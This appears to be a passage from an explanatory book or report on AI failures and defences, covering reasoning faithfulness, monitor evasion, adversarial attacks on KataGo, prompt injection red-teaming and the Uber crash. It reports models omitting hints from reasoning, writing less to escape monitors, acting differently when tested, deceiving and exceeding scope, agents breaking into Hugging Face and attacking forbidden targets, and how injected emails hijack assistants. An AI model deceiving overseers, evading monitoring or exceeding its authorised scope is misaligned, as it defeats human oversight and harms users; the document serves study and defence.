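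*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic that measured how often models mentioned the hints that had changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hints were longer than those that mentioned them, so a detailed explanation may still omit what changed the answer. Chen and colleagues also found that when reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This finding is directly relevant to the GPT-4o update, in which reinforcement learning rewarded approval.

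Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The models mentioned between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that influenced their answers, and this share depended more on how developers had trained a model than on its size. In the sycophancy tests, when a model gave in to someone's opinion, its reasoning mentioned the opinion in 53.9% of cases on average.

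Users who read only the final answers would notice even less, since a keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. These rates are rough, because it is hard to decide what counts as a mention. When Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on sycophancy hints some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance.

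Some researchers think that such experiments make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation that omits one influence is incomplete, but the remaining steps may still have led to the answer. A model can also mention a hint that had no effect. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young cites, add that developers can use incomplete reasoning to catch misbehaviour as long as it tends to correlate with that misbehaviour. This is a good reason to check a coding agent's reasoning for plans to disable a safeguard. It helps less with sycophancy, because the influence missing from the reasoning is the one the developer is looking for.

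Monitoring models by reading their reasoning may also be getting less effective. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than that of earlier models to contain incriminating information. In one test, Astra sometimes wrote much less when told that a monitor would read its reasoning, and this occasionally let it escape detection. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, in which case a monitor can judge only its actions. Most of the evidence of evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, so ordinary use may be safer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) still concludes that the company needs ways to audit models beyond reading their reasoning.

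### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research studies a model's internal computations instead of the text it writes. As a model processes a sentence, it produces large sets of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, or probe, to recognise the pattern of activations that accompanies a particular concept. Young cites work with probes suggesting that models' activations contain information about whether an answer is correct, and that their written reasoning leaves this information out. Such a probe might detect that a model's activations represent the flaws in a business plan while its reply praises the plan.

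In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tried a full audit. They trained a model to do whatever it had learned would score highly with reward systems, which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the hidden objective, using interpretability, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

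Later that year Anthropic used interpretability to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. Researchers found internal patterns linked to the model recognising that it was being tested, and suppressed them. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour had depended partly on those patterns, a dependence that behavioural tests alone would have missed.

A probe, like the shortcut detectors for X-ray collections, finds only what someone has chosen to look for. It can also detect information that the model does not use. Anthropic addressed this doubt in Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing the patterns. OpenAI was still investigating activation-based monitoring, among other alternatives, when Astra came out.

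### Deciding not to release

A test prevents harm only if a bad result can stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mostly to track progress, while the tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users. After rolling back the update, the company promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the trial results looked good.

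OpenAI found the faults in a later model before the public did. In September 2026 it cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex (CNA, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had done worse than its predecessor in two tests, one on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

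Waiting until release to test a model can be too late if the model acts on its own. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company then paused some training for two weeks. It now also requires models like Astra to pass alignment tests before its staff can use them widely.

A model can pass these tests and still have known faults. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though its reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute had also found that Astra attacked forbidden targets in 60 of 499 simulated cybersecurity challenges when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. OpenAI justified the release largely on the grounds that Astra had a better record of respecting restrictions than Sol. That comparison is useful, but a model that does better than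 its predecessor may still be unsafe for some tasks.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra was also easier than the one about the GPT-4o update, because Astra's test scores were bad. The GPT-4o update had good scores in April 2025, and the only warning came from a few testers who thought the model felt wrong. OpenAI has promised to stop a release over such warnings, but the GPT-6.1 decision did not test that promise.

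## Go programs beaten by opponents trained against them

Attackers cause some AI failures deliberately, whereas nobody intended GPT-4o to flatter its users. An attacker can search for inputs that make a model fail and use them to cause a failure every time, even if the weakness they exploit almost never matters in ordinary use.

Go is well suited to testing defences against such attacks because the best programs play far better than any human, an attacker can only make legal moves, and nobody disputes who won. Researchers nevertheless trained a program that won 97% of its games against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, even though amateurs can beat the attacking program.

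### How tiny changes add up

The simplest model to attack is a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose the inputs are the brightnesses of pixels, from 0 to 1, and the classifier reports a stop sign whenever S is above 0. An attacker may change each pixel by at most e. To lower the score as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight and brightens every pixel that has a negative one:

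Largest fall in S = e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

With 1,000 pixels, weights of 0.01 (positive or negative) and e = 0.03, the score can fall by at most 0.03 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 0.3. This can lower a stop sign's score from 0.2 to −0.1, so the classifier misses it, although no pixel has changed by more than 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.01.

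*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow et al., 2014) applied this reasoning to neural networks. A network has no single weight for each pixel, but an attacker can use gradients, as a heat map does, to find which way to shift each pixel. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

The linear explanation was generally accepted by 2016, according to *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016). But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks behave less linearly in the direction of an attack than in random directions. The method works on networks, but the reason may be more complicated than in the example above.

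### Training on the worst case

Robust training, which researchers usually call adversarial training, prepares a model for such inputs. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δᵢ| ≤ e of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the model's weights, x a training picture, y its correct label and δ the attacker's changes. L is the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The inner step searches for the changes that increase the loss most, usually by taking many small gradient steps and pulling back any pixel that has moved by more than e. The outer step then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered picture. Training repeats both steps over many pictures.

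Madry and colleagues argued that a model trained against this type of search would also resist a wide range of other attacks, according to *Improving Deep Learning Model Robustness Against Adversarial Attack* (2022). But the search may miss the worst input, in which case the model never trains on it.

Robust training can also make a model less accurate on ordinary pictures. Suppose a second linear classifier uses only five pixels, each with a weight of 0.2. It gives the stop sign a score of 0.15, less than the first classifier's 0.2, but an attacker can lower that score by only 0.03 × 5 × 0.2 = 0.03. Robust training would favour the second classifier, even though it ignores any useful information in the other 995 pixels.

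Researchers often measure robustness on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The public leaderboard RobustBench tests models with four attack methods, which can change each pixel by up to 8/255, or about 3%, in its most common test. *Auto-ART* (2026) selected ten RobustBench models, whose accuracy under attack ranged from 43.21% to 70.69%. The top model, which the paper describes as state of the art, still misclassified about three in ten pictures under attack.

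Without an attack, the same model classifies about 93% of pictures correctly, while the best ordinary classifiers exceed 99%. Some of this gap may come from differences in network design, so *VanillaBench* (2026) also looks up the accuracy of an ordinary model with the same design as each robust one.

### What a certificate covers

A good leaderboard score means only that particular attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer for a given picture. The proof is simple for the first linear classifier. A stop sign with a score of 0.4 is safe at e = 0.03 because no attacker can lower the score by more than 0.3. For a neural network, software must calculate a limit on how far the changes could shift the output. This limit is often larger than the shift they can actually cause, so some safe pictures get no certificate.

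A certificate covers only the type of change it specifies. If a sticker on the sign turns 50 white pixels with positive weights black, the score falls by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, from 0.4 to −0.1. The certificate was valid, but it did not cover large changes to a few pixels. A certificate also does not guarantee that the model's original answer was correct.

A small change to a Go position is hard to define, because a single stone can decide a game. Go also has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, far too many to check. Researchers therefore measure a Go program's robustness by training opponents to beat it.

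### How KataGo lost

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches before each move. Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a weak professional, and with roughly 100 visits it plays better than any human.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacking program learned only from its own moves and used KataGo's network to predict the replies. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as its results improved.

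Go ends when both players pass, and the first successful attack got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the new rule created another weakness, because KataGo had to throw away stones in some positions where passing was the best move.

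When the researchers repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different attack. It also worked on unpatched KataGo, winning 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, it still won 72% of 50 games. Training this attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by a later estimate.

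The attacker beats KataGo by exploiting one specific mistake. It is still a weak Go player. It played more than 2,300 games on a public server and ranked at about the level of a novice.

### What KataGo misjudged

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker places a small group that looks lost, and KataGo surrounds it with a connected ring of stones. The attacker then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the group inside first, but it wrongly treats the ring as safe. It typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

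In a game that Wang and colleagues analysed in detail, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones until move 189. Someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found the right move.

KataGo's developer gave a likely reason in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a summary of later experiments. Ring-shaped groups are rare when KataGo plays itself, so it has too few examples to learn from, and what it learns about other groups does not carry over well enough. The attacker therefore deliberately creates a distribution shift by steering the game towards positions KataGo rarely saw in training.

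More search helps, but not reliably. Researchers tested KataGo on five positions from games it had lost with a million visits per move. Each position still had a move that would have avoided the loss, but KataGo chose a losing move every time, even with a billion visits.

A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from the attacker's games and used it without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. By contrast, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, received a two-stone advantage when he beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). In the deciding game he used sound, ordinary play, avoiding fights and securing territory.

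### Three defences

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses for Go programs and trained new attackers against each defended program.

KataGo's developers had introduced the first defence in December 2022, when they set 0.08% of its practice games to start from positions typical of the ring attack. They later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternately trained KataGo to resist the latest attacker and the attacker to beat the improved KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's network at the time combined information from small neighbouring areas, which seemed a plausible reason why it misjudged large rings.

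The table shows how often ring attacks succeeded after the attacker had adapted. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it started from, as a share of that used to train the defended program.

| Defence | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| None | 10 million | 72% | 10% |
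| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of robust training | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of robust training | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

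The transformer's 467% is misleading because it includes the computing used to train the original ring attacker, from which the transformer's attacker was adapted. Training the original attacker took four times as much computing as training the transformer, but adapting it took less than training the transformer did. Even without adaptation, the original attacker won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits, although it is a weak player and had never played against that program.

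Another attacker, which did not rely on rings, got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo. KataGo's developer found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the rule. He suspects the rule matters so rarely that the network never learned when to apply it.

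The nine rounds of training also seem to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original, undefended KataGo won 66% of games against the version with this training.

### Why the attacker must know the defence

Testing a defence only against old attacks can make it look more effective than it is. In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from the gift attack and the latest ring attack to its training. By May, the gift attack's success rate had fallen from 91% to zero and the ring attack's from 65% to 3%. But a newly adapted ring attacker beat the same version in 75% of games.

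Image classifiers have a similar problem. Suppose a developer protects the first stop-sign classifier by rounding every pixel to the nearest 0.1. A very small change to a pixel now usually has no effect on the score, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and attacks that follow gradients fail.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can instead look for pixels close to a rounding boundary. If brightnesses are evenly spread, a shift of 0.03 pushes about 300 of the 1,000 pixels over a boundary in the harmful direction, and each then changes by 0.1. The score falls by 300 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.3, as much as before. The defence kept the test from detecting the weakness without making the classifier any safer. *Auto-ART* therefore screens models for warning signs, such as a large gap between the results of attacks that use the model's gradients and attacks that do not.

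A real attacker can often run a copy of the system, so it is fair for testers to let theirs do the same. Wang and colleagues let their attacker query KataGo's network on any position but not see its weights. Anyone can do this with a public program or a commercial one they have bought. Keeping a system secret helps somewhat. Without retraining, the ring attacker won only 6.1% of games against another strong program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against a third, ELF OpenGo. But the team's Go expert also beat Leela Zero with the ring strategy, so an attack learned on a public system can threaten a secret one.

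Some later results are hard to interpret because the new network was not tested against an attacker trained to beat it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined transformer layers with the older type of network. Its measure of how likely the ring attack was to succeed fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. This measure was calculated from 24 existing games that Wang and colleagues had supplied, so it does not show how the new network would do against such an attacker.

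The question has become more pressing because KataGo is moving to transformers. Its website announced the first official release to support them in July 2026 and described the new models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. They may also be more robust, but the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built was defeated, which is a reason to test the new models before assuming so.

### Whether raising the cost is enough

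An imperfect defence can be enough if an attack takes more resources than the attacker stands to gain. Some evidence suggests that robust training increases the resources needed. Tseng and colleagues trained a new attacker against the KataGo that had been through nine rounds of such training. The attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and training it further did not help. The attacker against the original KataGo had quickly learned to win at higher visit counts too. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more robust training could make exploiting KataGo take too many resources to be worthwhile.

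The computing needed for a successful attack has increased only modestly so far. Training the original ring attacker took about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, and training the attacker that beat the May 2024 version took about 3,700, including the earlier attacker it was built on. Someone who already had that earlier program needed only 293 more days, or about $14,000 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. That might deter someone who wants to cheat at online Go, but not a criminal who expects to make millions by fooling a bank's fraud detector.

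Once an attacker has found a winning strategy, people can copy it without repeating the search, as the Go expert did with several of the new attacks. The owner can respond by retraining the system to resist the known attack. In the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them. But an owner who wants to fix weaknesses before anyone exploits them has to do that search too.

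The less hopeful view is that robust training protects a program only against the attacks it trained on. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, and an amateur could defend against virtually all of them. KataGo had trained on many rings but still had not learned a general defense. Its developer points out that rings can differ in size, in the groups inside and around them, and in many other ways. The number of combinations is enormous, and each attacker settles on one or two that work.

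Both views fit the results, because KataGo's defences made attacks harder without removing the underlying mistake. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might still remove it, if researchers can generate them more efficiently. They also suggest replacing pure self-play with training against a wider range of strategies, or updating a program during an attack.

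Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so other systems could be easier to protect. But Go also helps the defender by limiting the attacker to a choice of at most a few hundred moves each turn, while someone attacking an AI assistant that reads email can write anything.

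## Email and web assistants hijacked by hidden instructions

Many AI assistants read a user's emails, documents and web pages, and can also send messages, change files or buy things. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that such an assistant reads, and the assistant follows them against its user's wishes. The outsider doesn't need to break into the assistant. For example, a user might ask for a summary of their inbox, and instructions hidden in one email might lead the assistant to forward private messages to a stranger.

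### Why an assistant confuses data with commands

A language model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To summarise an inbox, the software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the emails into one long text. The model then produces its reply by predicting one token after another. Developers put markers between the parts and train the model to prioritise some parts, but the markers are also tokens, and an attacker can imitate them.

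Database programmers faced a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. They solved it by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent separation. Training and markers make a model more likely to treat an email as data but do not guarantee it.

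### EchoLeak and similar flaws

In 2025 the security company Aim Security found that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's content. When it retrieved the researchers' email, it followed the instructions inside, collected information from outside the email and put it into a web request that an attacker could read. The employee did not have to click anything. *EchoLeak* (2025), a paper named after the flaw, calls it the first real-world attack of this kind on an AI product in use.

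Anything Copilot could look up for the employee was potentially at risk. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft fixed the problem in its own service and reported no known attacks on customers.

However, victims may not notice such a leak. A related flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when a user had connected it to Gmail. The tool sent the stolen data from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers could have missed it. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak in early August 2025, after receiving a report in June, and there is no evidence of real victims either.

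*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw found in February 2024, before EchoLeak. A phishing email made Copilot gather sensitive information from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user had to click for the attack to work. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, but EchoLeak later achieved much the same result without a click.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are now developing tools for these attacks. The reported Morse code attack on a Grok-linked trading bot suggests that manipulating AI agents can already be profitable.

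### How red teams test assistants

The organisers of a red-teaming exercise first decide which systems to test, what the attacker may control and which actions would count as harm. They usually build a simulated workplace, so that a successful attack does not send out real money or real medical records.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition that the AI security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated settings for prizes totalling $171,800. More than 62,000 of their about 1.8 million attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Automated judges ruled on each entry first, and participants could appeal to human experts at government institutes.

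Every model failed repeatedly. Instructions hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. These rates are higher than 3.4% because they are measured per session, and a session can include several attempts.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with stricter criteria, in which 464 people attacked 13 models using only hidden instructions. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. A program verified that the assistant had carried out the harmful action, and a language model checked that the assistant's final reply did not give the attack away. In one scenario, the attacker had to make the assistant mark an email about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of an otherwise ordinary summary, so the user would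 miss the deadline.

The participants succeeded in 8,648 of about 272,000 attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios.

Automated testers can try far more attacks than people can. Gray Swan's program Shade uses search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers to improve its attacks, much as the Go researchers trained programs to beat KataGo. But people still find tricks that can then be automated. In the 2026 competition, one participant's template presented the task as a simulation and, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

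Organisers of such tests have to report the flaws they find without helping criminals exploit them. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full data to the UK and US government institutes. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on an openly available model but on none of the closed commercial models.

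The last step is to retest each attack repeatedly. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Many attacks did not work reliably even on the model they had originally succeeded against, so one failed rerun does not prove that a developer has fixed a flaw. An attack that works half the time will still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time.

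### The newest success rates

In September 2026, Anthropic published results for its model Claude Fable 5.1 on a newer version of this test, which Gray Swan ran. The new version contains 1,804 attacks that had worked well across different models. The table shows how often an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of tries.

| Model | 1 try | 10 tries | 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
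| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, against which attacks succeeded within 15 tries 9.2% of the time. For most other models, the rate was between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was weakest when it controlled a computer through the screen, where attacks succeeded within 15 tries 4.1% of the time.

These scores depend heavily on which attacks the test includes. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries on an earlier version of the test. The model's rate was more than twice as high in the September results, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

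The Decoder also reported that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. This is a very good result, but if the scenarios were a random sample of possible browser attacks, it would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

Fixed lists of attacks also miss new ones an attacker might invent. Anthropic therefore also used Shade, giving it 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra filters, 9.26% of the attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios.

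This was partly because a safeguard against hacking made the system easier to hijack. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's software can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which handled about 95% of the requests that received a valid response in this test. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests Opus 4.8 handled and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

### What a low success rate promises

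If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 tries, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.366, or about 63%.

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

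According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model controlled a computer through the screen. At least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The attempts were not independent, because independent attempts at the single-attack rate would almost certainly have produced a success within 25. In a restricted coding setting, all 200 attempts on the same model failed.

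The formula overstates the risk here because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always work on one task in 100 and never on the other 99. The average success rate is 1% per try, but the chance that at least one of 100 tries on a randomly chosen task succeeds is also only 1%. But an attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts.

A low attack success rate protects someone whose assistant reads a single malicious email, but it is less reassuring for the company that runs the assistant, because an attacker can send the same email to every user. If the email works on 0.1% of a million inboxes, the attacker hijacks 1,000 assistants.

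The competitors in 2026 could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers usually have to guess both, and repeated failures may expose them, so these rates do not predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for single-step attacks. They did not test attacks that build up over several exchanges.

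### Training against injected instructions

The obvious way to fix the flaws that red teaming finds is robust training on the attacks that exposed them. The Gemini results show that newer models resist injections better, but companies change many things between versions, so the improvement may not all come from such training. Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to make models resistant. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between models' scores on a hard science test and their resistance to attack, and it could easily be due to chance.

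Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated. The 2026 competition also had this problem: 63 of its successful entries were nearly identical copies of the simulation template, so a developer who counted each success as a separate flaw would overestimate how many the testers had found.

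New attacks on AI assistants keep appearing, as new ring attacks on the Go program KataGo did after it was trained on known ones. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026. Their targets included Anthropic's browser assistant.

### Filtering what the assistant reads

An input filter checks emails, web pages and other outside material before the model acts on them. Anthropic measured the effect of its filters, which it calls probes, by running Shade with and without them.

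| Model (with reasoning on) | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken, no filter | Scenarios broken, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The filter stopped 78% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but a persistent attacker could still succeed in nearly half of the scenarios. In the screen-control test of Opus 4.6, safeguards only lowered the attack success rate after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%.

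*Beyond guardrails*, an engineering article from the software company Red Hat, explains that a small filter model may miss an attack hidden in a puzzle or role-play that the main model can decode. A filter as capable as the main model would catch more, but it slows every request and costs more because it uses more tokens. Blocking known phrases is even weaker because, as David C points out, an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

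False alarms are another problem. Suppose that 10 of every 100,000 emails contain an injection, and that a filter catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless emails. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 8 correct ones, so only 0.8% of its alarms would be correct (its positive predictive value). People who used such a filter every day might switch it off, as the University of Michigan did with its sepsis alerts.

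### Limiting what the assistant may do

The third defence is to accept that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. EchoLeak depended on an assistant that could read an outsider's text, access private data and send information out. Removing any one of these abilities would have stopped the leak. Amazon took this approach when researchers found that its business assistant, Amazon Q, could leak data through links. According to *Trust No AI*, the company stopped the assistant from displaying clickable links, which blocked those leaks whatever an email contained. The change made the assistant slightly less convenient to use.

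David C recommends a more general rule from an online discussion between two software developers. While an assistant processes text from someone, it should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email could summarise it but could not search the company's files or send messages. Ordinary software would enforce the limit, so an attacker could not remove it by giving the model instructions.

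Hijacking is hard to prevent because people want assistants to act on what they read. To pay the invoices in a user's inbox, an assistant must read strangers' emails and send money. The Record reports that the person who proposed one solution accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

David C points to a more flexible design, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) at Google and ETH Zurich, that gives up less of the assistant's usefulness. One model plans the actions from the user's request alone. A second model reads the untrusted text but cannot use any tools, and ordinary software checks where each piece of data came from before allowing an action. On a standard set of assistant tasks, the protected system completed 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected one. Unlike training or filtering, the design guarantees that certain attacks cannot work. The guarantee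 covers only the rules that someone has written, and an injection could still make a summary false.

### Whether anyone can solve the problem completely

David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable and warns buyers against products that claim to stop it. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its privileges. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

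OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem of hidden instructions may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Anthropic is more optimistic and described Opus 5 as nearly immune in its own products, though it still adds filters and a second program that blocks dangerous actions. Dziemian and colleagues, who include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and UK and US government institutes, concluded that developers need to restrict what assistants can do as well as train models to resist attacks.

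The latest results give less reason for pessimism about how often attacks succeed. An attack that works once in 1,000 tries is much less dangerous than one that works once in 12, the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the 2026 competition. But a low success rate is still not a guarantee against attack, and David C's argument is about guarantees. He advises organisations that cannot tolerate the remaining risk not to use a language model for the task. SQL injection caused a decade of data leaks before safer methods became standard, and he fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build assistants into most of their software without planning for hidden instructions.

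## The Uber test car that delayed braking

Software that controls a car can kill someone with one mistake. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software hit and killed a woman as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact but, by design, delayed braking for one second.

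Uber had added this delay, called "action suppression", to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that did not exist. The delay worked like a high decision threshold, because the car braked hard only if the evidence of danger lasted.

### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from data the car recorded. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

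| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the two paths above |
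| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Standing partly in the car's lane; car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds; car plans to slow gently |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the steering wheel |

The car slowed slightly in the last seconds only because it was due to turn right at the next junction. The operator did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

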